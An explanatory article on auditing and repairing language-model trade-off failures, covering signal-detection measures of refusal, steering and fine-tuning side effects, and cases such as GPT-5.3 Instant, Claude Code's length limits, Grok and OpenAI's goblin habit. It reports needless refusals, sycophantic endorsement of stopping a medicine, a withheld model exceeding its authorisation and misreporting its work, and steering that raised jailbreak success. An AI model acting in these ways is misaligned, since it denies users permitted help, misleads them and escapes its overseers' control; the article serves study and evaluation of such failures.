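# Choosing and verifying remedies after an audit finds a language model trade-off failure

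## What is a trade-off failure, and what must an audit report before it can be fixed?

Companies deploy large language models, which are programs that generate text, as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents. Developers train a model towards several objectives at once, including helpfulness, safety, honesty, warmth and brevity. These objectives usually agree. For example, a short, correct, friendly answer to a question about train times serves all of them. Sometimes they conflict, and the model's answer favours one over another. A trade-off failure occurs when a model serves one objective but compromises another to an unacceptable degree. Developers and outside researchers find such failures through audits, which are structured examinations of how a deployed system behaves. A remedy is any change a team makes to the model or the system around it to correct what the audit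 found.

Over-refusal means declining requests that the model should answer, which sacrifices helpfulness for safety. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran twelve models on scenarios that force a choice between two values, and found some plain mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Some larger models refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is a routine technical term, while smaller models answered.

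Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. It is hard to identify because developers want warmth, and a warm answer can look much like a sycophantic one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions that must all hold. The user gives a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the answer shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the answer epistemically worse, for instance by dropping a correction or a relevant alternative. One person wrote on Reddit in 2025 that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). The decision is the cue, and ChatGPT's support for it is the shift. Sympathy alone would not meet the third condition, which depends on what the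 answer left out about the risks of stopping.

### Where a remedy can act

A question typed into a chatbot passes through several components before an answer comes back, and a team can intervene at any of them. Routing rules pick the model that handles the request. Default settings fix such things as the usual length of an answer or whether the system draws on earlier conversations. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, out of the user's view in most products. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, flags requests or answers so that the system can block them or reroute them. (Rerouting a flagged request to a less capable model, instead of refusing it, is a fallback.)

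Other remedies act on the model itself. Targeted fine-tuning changes its weights, the numbers set in training, by training it further on one behaviour. Activation steering alters the model's internal activity, the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt, without changing the weights.

An audit that examines only answers can easily attribute a failure to the wrong component, because the user gets the same unhelpful refusal whether a classifier or the model's weights caused it. Zhang and colleagues traced the biology refusals mainly to a classifier that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4. For the Rust refusals, they suggest heavier safety training in the larger models, which would put the cause in the weights. Retraining Opus 4 would not have helped the biology student, since the classifier would still have blocked the request.

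### Balance point and discrimination

A model that refuses too many harmless requests may have either of two faults. One is a wrong balance point, where the model responds quite differently to harmful and harmless requests but refuses too readily. The other is poor discrimination, where the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of request, and moving the balance point will not help much.

A single accuracy figure hides the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark on which a model must choose whether to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models were about equally good at telling apart the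 examples that needed the tool and those that didn't, so gemma needed to call it more often and Phi less often.

Signal detection theory, which describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold, gives each fault its own number. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses and F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. Then

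d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher d' ("d-prime") means better discrimination. The criterion, c, is the balance point, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse.

Suppose that an audit finds a model refusing 90% of harmful prompts and 12% of harmless ones, and that the team tries two remedies. (The figures are invented.)

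| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 12% | 1.282 + 1.175 = 2.46 | −0.05 |
| Remedy A | 97% | 28% | 1.881 + 0.583 = 2.46 | −0.65 |
| Remedy B | 95% | 6% | 1.645 + 1.555 = 3.20 | −0.05 |

Remedy A did not change d'. The model catches more harmful prompts only because it now refuses more of everything, and its refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled. Remedy B improved discrimination and barely changed the balance point. Yet A would score higher than B, 97% to 95%, on a test set of only harmful prompts. The team could reach 97% with B by lowering the threshold a little, and the formula predicts that the model would then refuse about 9% of harmless prompts, instead of 28% with A.

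Moving the threshold is sometimes the right repair, as it was for gemma. It is a false repair when a team moves the threshold of a model that discriminates badly and reports the result as better judgement. Some remedies seem to move the threshold with little effect on discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth tried eight families of system prompt on 13 models, each at three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a default for doubtful cases. As the instructions became clearer, the mean threshold (c) fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while mean discrimination (d') stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Dong and colleagues found something similar when they used activation steering on five models on When2Call. All five called the tool more readily, but none gained more than half a percentage point of accuracy. Training on correct labels, by contrast, improved discrimination and also moved the threshold.

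The same logic applies to sycophancy. An audit should count how often the model disagrees with the user in two groups of prompts, those where the user is wrong and those where the user is right. A remedy that makes the model contradict everybody will score very well on the first group.

The value of d' depends on how hard the test prompts are, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same prompts both times. The formula assumes that evidence for harmful and harmless prompts has the same bell-shaped spread. It also treats all answers other than refusals alike, so a clarifying question counts the same as full compliance. A refusal rate of 0% or 100% gives an infinite z, which Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. With that correction, 50 refusals out of 50 prompts give a z of 2.33 and 500 out of 500 give 3.09, so an audit should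 report counts as well as percentages.

Wording can also distort the balance point. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their yes-or-no questions so that "No" meant "act". For four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No".

### What a usable finding contains

Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text for performance auditors, divides a finding into criteria (what ought to happen), condition (what does happen), cause and effect. A similar finding for a language model might read as follows. The developer's published rules require the model to answer all 200 harmless chemistry questions in the test. The March release, in the web app with default settings, refused 24 of them (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 17%) and 180 of 200 harmful ones. Students lose ordinary help with coursework, but a looser threshold would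 let more dangerous requests through. The auditor attaches all 400 questions.

The attached prompts matter most, because without them nobody can check the finding or test a repair against it. They should include any earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, if the auditor has it. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the finding should also give the number of attempts per prompt. The team needs the interval to judge whether a later improvement is real, since a fall from 12% to 10% on 200 questions could be chance.

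Reports often give little detail about where a failure occurs. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, which can matter because of local law. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and people who file reports prefer the shorter ones.

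OpenAI's update of GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 shows why the channel matters. According to Infobae, the new version serves logged-out users and those on ChatGPT's free and Go plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after using up their messages with the main model. A subscriber could therefore run into one of Luna's faults late in a busy day and be unable to reproduce it the next morning. A report that named only "ChatGPT" could send engineers to the wrong model.

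The same update is a good argument for reporting harm on both sides of the trade-off. OpenAI wanted shorter and less flattering answers. On HealthBench, its set of health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 characters to 2,970, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. On the harder version of the test the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Factual error rates rose on all six of OpenAI's measures, though they stayed below those of the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. An audit that measured only length and flattery would have recorded a success. (The next section takes up why repairs have side effects like these.)

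An audit also needs to report how serious the errors are, not just how many there are. Li and colleagues grade sycophantic answers on how badly they depart from honest reasoning and how much is at stake for the user. Mildly over-praising a poem ranks low on both, while supporting a user's decision to stop taking a medicine could rank high on both.

Outside auditors can supply the cause less often than any other part of the report, because they cannot see the classifiers and routing rules. Comparisons can still narrow it down. For example, Opus 4 refused and Sonnet 4 did not, which pointed to the classifier.

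### The standard of correct behaviour

"Unacceptable cost" has no meaning until someone defines what is acceptable. Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw therefore requires the violation of some policy, explicit or implicit. An explicit policy is much better, and some developers now publish one. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a public target helps people tell a bug from a feature, and that it wants the Spec to be usable for diagnosing incidents.

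The Spec separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. Tone and length are weak defaults that may adapt to context. Truthfulness and objectivity are stronger defaults that only an explicit instruction overrides, so a slanted answer is a failure if nobody asked for it. A curt answer is not a failure if the developer's system prompt asked for one, so the auditor has to check the prompt first.

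OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update retired most of the detailed style guidance but kept the default of objectivity. Users may ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses they would like to hear it. An auditor can use one of the new examples directly as a sycophancy test. In it, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the right answer gives both supporters' and critics' views.

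A finding should cite the dated version of the Spec, because the specific rule behind a complaint about style in September may have been removed by November. The Spec covers only the model, not the whole product, so it may not settle a dispute about a classifier or a routing rule.

A published standard also doesn't settle every dispute about the model. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Zhang and colleagues had found contradictions in an earlier version of the spec. One principle required models to assume good intentions while others restricted risky information, so on some research questions both answering and refusing broke a rule. In another case, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do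 more harm than good. This looks like over-refusal under the principle that no topic is off limits, but correct under the principle of factual accuracy.

This ambiguity affects the measured failure rate. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same 5,000 responses against the Spec. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.42. The scenarios were built to provoke conflict, so judges should disagree less on ordinary traffic. Even so, a team could cut its reported failure rate by about 12 points just by changing the judge.

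Fine-tuning on such labels would train the disagreement into the weights. Li and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, arguing that a better detector doesn't help until someone specifies the boundary. The team therefore has to rule on the disputed prompts before it chooses a remedy. Each ruling should preferably take the form used in the Spec, a short prompt near the boundary with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. The graders then label the audit's prompts again under the ruling, and that second count is the baseline for judging any repair. Prompts the graders still disagree on should stay out of the baseline until whoever owns the specification decides them.

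## Why can repairing one objective damage another?

A repair can work and still cause damage elsewhere, as when OpenAI shortened GPT-6 Luna's answers and factual errors rose. This can happen in at least three ways. The remedy may move the model's threshold for all inputs, including those it already handled well. The repaired and damaged behaviours may depend on the same parts of the network. Further training can also change answers to prompts that look nothing like the training examples.

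### A threshold moved for every input

A language model represents a prompt internally as a vector, a long list of numbers. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction among these vectors controls refusal in a range of chat models. According to the research review in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), erasing or amplifying that direction let them control whether a model complied with harmful requests.

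Write r for the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h for the vector of some prompt. The product r · h is then roughly the prompt's refusal score, and the model refuses if the score is high enough. Suppose a team makes the model more cautious by adding a fixed amount α along r to every prompt's vector. The new score is

r · (h + αr) = r · h + α

The score rises by α for a question about nerve gas and by the same α for a question about cleaning an oven. That is equivalent to lowering the threshold by α. The prompts that change sides are those that were just below the threshold, and they include both harmful requests that the model used to miss and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Both groups shift by the same amount, so d' stays the same, as it did for Remedy A in the earlier example. (Real networks aren't linear, so this is only an approximation.)

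Developers adjust thresholds in released models too. In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests because the models had become easier to jailbreak. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.) This may well have been the right decision. If it had a downside, the models would refuse more harmless requests about the same subjects, so those are the requests to test.

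Something similar may happen with agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. An agent that meets an obstacle can press on or stop and ask. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that it was less lazy than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes her describing a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness. A general increase in persistence would explain why the model was both less lazy and more likely to exceed its authorisation. It wouldn't explain the poor reporting, and Jain's statement doesn't identify a cause for either problem.

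### Features shared by two behaviours

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) found that a more truthful model was less safe, which a moved threshold doesn't explain. The paper studies hallucination, defined as false or misleading output from a model that has access to the correct facts. Most of its experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

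The first tests used two existing methods, ITI and TruthX, which make a model more truthful by altering its internal activity. Both raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also raised the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

The team then built an adjustable version. They trained a small add-on to answer TruthfulQA questions incorrectly, used it to find a "hallucination direction", and steered the model in the opposite direction with increasing strength. AdvBench and StrongReject are sets of harmful requests.

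| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy kept rising as steering got stronger, so the loss of safety is unlikely to come from steering breaking the model in general. The loss was also far from proportional to the gain in accuracy. Between strengths 2 and 3, accuracy rose by less than 5 points while attack success on AdvBench rose from 2.2% to 27.9%. A team that tested safety only at strength 2 and then raised the strength to 3 would have missed this increase.

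To find the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues examined attention heads, units in each layer of the network that carry information from one part of a text to another. They disabled one head at a time and measured how far the log-probability of a right and of a wrong answer fell. The influence of a head is

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer)

A head with a positive C supports the wrong answer. The team then identified the heads that support refusal by repeating the search with a refusal and a harmful answer as the two options. The two sets of heads overlapped notably, and steering towards truthfulness weakened the refusal heads. When the team patched out the top 20 overlapping heads in the unsteered model, attack success rose significantly.

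I'd call the overlap likely but not proven.

The refusal search used 157 harmful prompts on which the truthfulness steering had already broken the refusal, which favours finding heads that the steering affects. The patching test also compared disabling 20 heads with disabling none, so disabling any 20 heads might have weakened refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) included a random-head comparison in a separate experiment and found that removing heads tied to refusal lowered refusals more than removing random heads did. That supports the existence of refusal heads, but not their overlap with heads involved in hallucination.

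### Side effects across nine risks

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, looked for side effects more widely. They took 14 published models to which developers had applied a defence against one kind of risk (safety, unfair bias or loss of privacy), and compared each with its undefended original. The set covered 12 defence strategies, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and "unlearning", which trains a model to forget something. The team scored every model on nine risks, five times each, and reported relative changes:

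change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before × 100%

A rise of 20% could therefore mean a move from 10% to 12%.

All four fairness defences made models comply with more harmful instructions (a relative rise of 9% to 72%) and refuse more harmless requests (10% to 20%). Moving a threshold can't cause both changes, because it shifts both refusal rates in the same direction. Here the refusal rate fell for harmful requests (H) and rose for harmless ones (F), so d' must have fallen, meaning the defences made the models worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

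Four of the five safety defences also significantly increased leakage of real email addresses from the training data. Three of those four made the model refuse direct requests for private information more often, so a test using only direct requests would have indicated that privacy had improved.

Some side effects were beneficial. One safety-trained model, Beaver-7B, made 31% fewer errors in recognising stereotypes. On the same Llama 2 chat model, one privacy defence raised that error rate by 45% and another lowered it by 47%, so the side effect depended on the method as well as the pair of objectives.

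Meng and colleagues trace the conflicts to individual neurons that raise one risk and lower another. In one Mistral model, they found about 458 neurons tied to fairness, of which 26 had the opposite effect on privacy. Across models, neurons with such opposing effects made up less than 10% of those tied to a risk. For most defences, the change in these neurons' activity matched the direction of the side effect, though this is a correlation. The team suggests sparing these neurons during fine-tuning but has not yet tested this.

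The models had at most 13 billion parameters and ran without a commercial product's external filters. The significance tests compare repeated runs on the same prompts, so they measure randomness in the output but not variation from the choice of prompts. Even a relative change of 0.49% counted as significant, so the small effects deserve little weight.

### Training that spreads beyond its examples

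Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps to make the desired answer to each training example more likely. The model uses the same weights for every other prompt, so each step also slightly changes its other answers. Training doesn't penalise those changes unless the data include prompts that reveal them, so many small steps in a consistent direction can add up to a large, unintended change in another behaviour.

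Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless multiple-choice questions about common sense. Attack success rose from 0.77% to 9.23% on AdvBench and from 0.32% to 9.90% on StrongReject. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, it rose only to 2.88% on AdvBench and 0.96% on StrongReject. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 0.19% on AdvBench and raised it from 1.28% to 3.51% on StrongReject.

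The researchers argue that fine-tuning dampens the attention heads that contribute to wrong answers, some of which also support refusal. Earlier researchers had offered compatible explanations, blaming training settings or overlap between the weight changes that a task needs and those that affect safety.

Harmful examples in the training data do much more damage. When the team added harmful instructions with harmful answers, equal to 10% of the data, attack success on AdvBench reached 85.96% with ordinary fine-tuning. A repair for over-refusal can create the same kind of mixture, because it trains the model to answer prompts that sound alarming, and some of them may really be harmful. Verbal habits can also spread through training, as in the goblin case in the next section.

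### GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026 as an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. Users had complained that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely and could be preachy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) includes an example about trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, in which the old model's reply began with a long explanation of what it couldn't help with, while the new model's reply immediately offered help and requested the bow's draw weight and the arrow's mass. OpenAI says the update significantly reduced needless refusals and cut hallucinations on high-stakes questions by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without.

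OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of test conversations in which each model avoided output that breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Two months later, the company tested both models again for the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

| Category | 5.2, March | 5.3, March | 5.2, May | 5.3, May |
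|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.926 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.857 |
| Self-harm | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.884 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.925 |
| Graphic violence | 0.852 | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.867 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.832 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.927 |

In March the failure rate on sexual content rose from 7.4% to 13.4%. OpenAI acknowledged regressions on sexual content and self-harm. The self-harm score also fell in longer simulated conversations, from 0.920 to 0.911. OpenAI said the drops in the scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour had low statistical significance.

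In the May figures, the drops on sexual content and self-harm persisted, but the drop on graphic violence reversed and the gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour disappeared. The May test wasn't an exact repeat, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model. GPT-5.5 Instant then scored 0.806 on sexual content, a further drop that was statistically significant.

Results on health were mixed. The HealthBench score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%, and the score on the hard version fell from 26.8% to 25.9%, while answer length stayed about the same. GPT-5.3 Instant was better at asking for missing information (up 4.4 points) and at expressing uncertainty that no further information could resolve (up 4.0). It was worse at handling emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more context before referring someone to care (down 10.1).

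The card doesn't establish that fewer refusals caused the regressions. A model that refuses less readily would fit the results on sexual content and self-harm, particularly since any refusal passes this test, even a needless one. But if a single refusal threshold had moved for all categories, the other scores should have fallen too, and in March the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose by 9 points. OpenAI also changed the model's tone, its use of web results and its factual accuracy in the same release. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to test a version in which only the refusal behaviour had changed. The card also has no test of harmless prompts, so an outsider can't calculate d' or c.

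OpenAI responded differently to the two regressions. On self-harm, it reviewed online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Both results could be right, since a benchmark of hard cases can detect failures that are rare in ordinary traffic. On sexual content, OpenAI pointed to system-level safeguards in ChatGPT. According to the May card, the benchmark runs without such safeguards, so the model can get worse while ChatGPT's users see little difference. Other products built on the same model may not have that protection.

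A lower score can also result from a fault in the test. When the larger GPT-5.5 seemed to regress on hate content, OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

### Are trade-offs inevitable?

When a model's ability to tell cases apart is fixed, reducing one error increases the other. Jain said of GPT-6.1 Astra, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. But a remedy that improves the model's ability to tell cases apart can reduce both errors, as Remedy B did.

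Models may have room to improve on one objective without getting worse on the other. *Turning the Spell Around* also describes work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. A model might therefore refuse a harmless question even though it internally represents the question as harmless. Tying refusal more closely to the harmfulness signal could correct this without making the model more permissive towards harmful requests.

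Mahmoud and colleagues similarly tried to separate refusal from hallucination. One attention head can carry several signals, so two behaviours may share a head without sharing a signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that such features have proved more informative than single neurons.

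The team identified features tied to refusal and features tied to wrong answers, and discarded any that appeared in both groups. During fine-tuning they then removed from each update, g, the part that would have altered the refusal features:

g⊥ = g − Π(g)

where Π(g) is the projection of g onto the space that the refusal features span. The rest of the update went ahead as usual.

Accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 80.75% with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning to 82.72% with the method, and attack success on AdvBench fell from 2.88% to 0.58%. Protecting randomly chosen features instead left attack success at 3.08%, so the choice of features mattered. However, average accuracy over seven tests was slightly lower, at 75.09% against 76.37% with LoRA. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless but alarming-sounding requests, so the method may have kept the model cautious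 without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The method also requires a trained autoencoder, which the researchers concede may limit its use at scale.

Other results also suggest that some apparent conflicts between objectives may come from the training method. *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap et al., 2026) reports that its training method, AlignX, improved helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty together on four models, though safety violations fell by only 4.3%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026) compared common training methods and found that different ones led on factual accuracy, on safety and on balancing brevity with initiative, although DPO was among the leaders on both accuracy and safety.

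A team can also improve discrimination without changing what the model understands about a prompt, by giving the system more information. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. Suppose that the normal setting refuses 90% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, and the strict setting 97% and 28%. Suppose also that flagged users send half of all harmful requests but only 2% of harmless ones. (The figures are invented.) If the strict setting applies only to them, the system refuses

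harmful: 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 90% = 93.5%

harmless: 0.02 × 28% + 0.98 × 12% = 12.3%

The system refuses 3.5 percentage points more of the harmful requests and only 0.3 points more of the harmless ones, and d' for the whole system rises from 2.46 to about 2.67. The benefit depends on how well the flag identifies users who send more harmful requests. If flagged users sent the same mix of requests as everyone else, the strict setting would only move the threshold for an arbitrary group of people. Even with a good flag, the system refuses 28% of flagged users' harmless requests, which isn't visible in the overall refusal rate of 12.3% for harmless requests.

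## What can a change to the system prompt fix, and what can it break?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt. Adding a line to the system prompt therefore changes the probabilities in every conversation that begins with that prompt, without changing the model's weights.

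A prompt change is the fastest remedy and the easiest to undo, because the developer only edits text and can reverse the edit if it turns out badly. That is why OpenAI changed the prompt first when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025. But a prompt change doesn't alter the weights, so any tendency that training put there can reappear in any product that runs the same model without the new prompt text.

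The new line also affects far more conversations than the ones it was written to fix. An instruction to be brief affects users who need twelve steps explained as well as those who want a summary. The model has to work out from each conversation how far the instruction applies, and if it judges such cases badly, the instruction alone won't improve its judgement. That may be why Gupta and Tanwisuth's clearer prompts lowered the threshold for refusal but hardly changed discrimination.

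### Claude Code's length limits

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works through a task in a series of tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test, and writes brief text between them. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes, two of which were deliberate trade-offs between objectives.

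One of the two concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users noticed the drop in capability, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

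The other was a line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, which according to Anthropic made it smarter on hard problems but also used more tokens. The line told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and text between tool calls to 25 words with no exception. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal tests and released the line with the model on 16 April.

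While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company deleted the length limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them. The earlier tests may have been accurate in what they measured, but they didn't include the one that showed the harm from the length limits.

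Anthropic doesn't explain why brevity hurt. One plausible reason is that an agent's own text becomes part of its input at the next step, so a plan or a note about a failed test can't help later if a 25-word limit leaves no room for it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured a related loss in a small model, Qwen3-4B, by asking it multiple-choice questions and then challenging each answer with "Are you sure?". The model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with at most 96 tokens for its reply, and 43.2% with 1,024. Lee's cap cut replies off in the middle, whereas a model under a word limit can choose what to leave out, so the two effects may differ a lot in size.

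The 3% figure is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't name the test or give a margin of error, and a search over many lines and many tests will turn up some drops by chance. A drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic didn't need strong proof before deleting the line, because deleting it had little downside.

A separate bug made the diagnosis harder. From 26 March to 10 April, once a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but uneven decline. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The company credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples.

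Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, still tests the effect of each line, and has built tools for reviewing prompt edits. Changes that might reduce intelligence get a longer trial and a gradual release. New guidance also restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Anthropic had written the limits to suit Opus 4.7, but they also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a part of the failure that is easy to miss.

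### Finding the line at fault

Anthropic's method is called line-by-line ablation. The team scores the model with the full prompt, removes one line, scores it again, and repeats this for every line:

effect of line i = score with the full prompt − score without line i

A negative effect means the model does better without the line. A prompt of 40 lines needs 41 runs of each test on each model, which is practical if the tests are automated.

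Ablating one line at a time can miss lines that do harm together. Suppose one line says "keep answers under 100 words", another says "don't explain your code", and either is enough to make the model leave out a warning. In this invented example, the model scores 80 with both lines, 80 with either one removed, and 84 with both removed. Ablation measures no effect for either line, although the pair lowers the score by 4 points. Testing every pair in a 40-line prompt would take another 780 runs. Removing whole blocks of related lines first and then narrowing the search takes fewer. Testing lines together matters for Claude Code, because Anthropic says the length limits did their damage in combination with other prompt changes.

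Ablation had already helped to explain a much worse failure, the offensive posts that the chatbot Grok produced on the social network X in July 2025. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the Grok account said that ablations and other experiments had identified three lines in the prompt. These lines told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to the statement, they sometimes led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The statement gives no measurements, so the size of each line's effect is unknown.

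In both cases the fault came from a line the developer had put in the prompt, so removing that line could fix it. A prompt change is a weaker remedy when the fault comes from training.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault of that kind. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in odd metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

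The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which made it a likely cause of the creature words, but it didn't explain why they were becoming more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

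OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The habit spread anyway. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop: the model wrote more answers containing the words, some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model then used the words even more readily. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many such examples, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

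OpenAI made the lasting repair in training, by removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering the training data. It also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. Retraining a large model over a verbal habit would have been hard to justify, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's developer prompt.

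The instruction, as quoted by Willison (2026), names six creatures and forbids talk of them, or of any other animal, unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. This ban is broader than the fault, so it also rules out harmless comparisons that a programmer would have enjoyed, such as one with an ant colony, although that loss is tiny in a coding tool.

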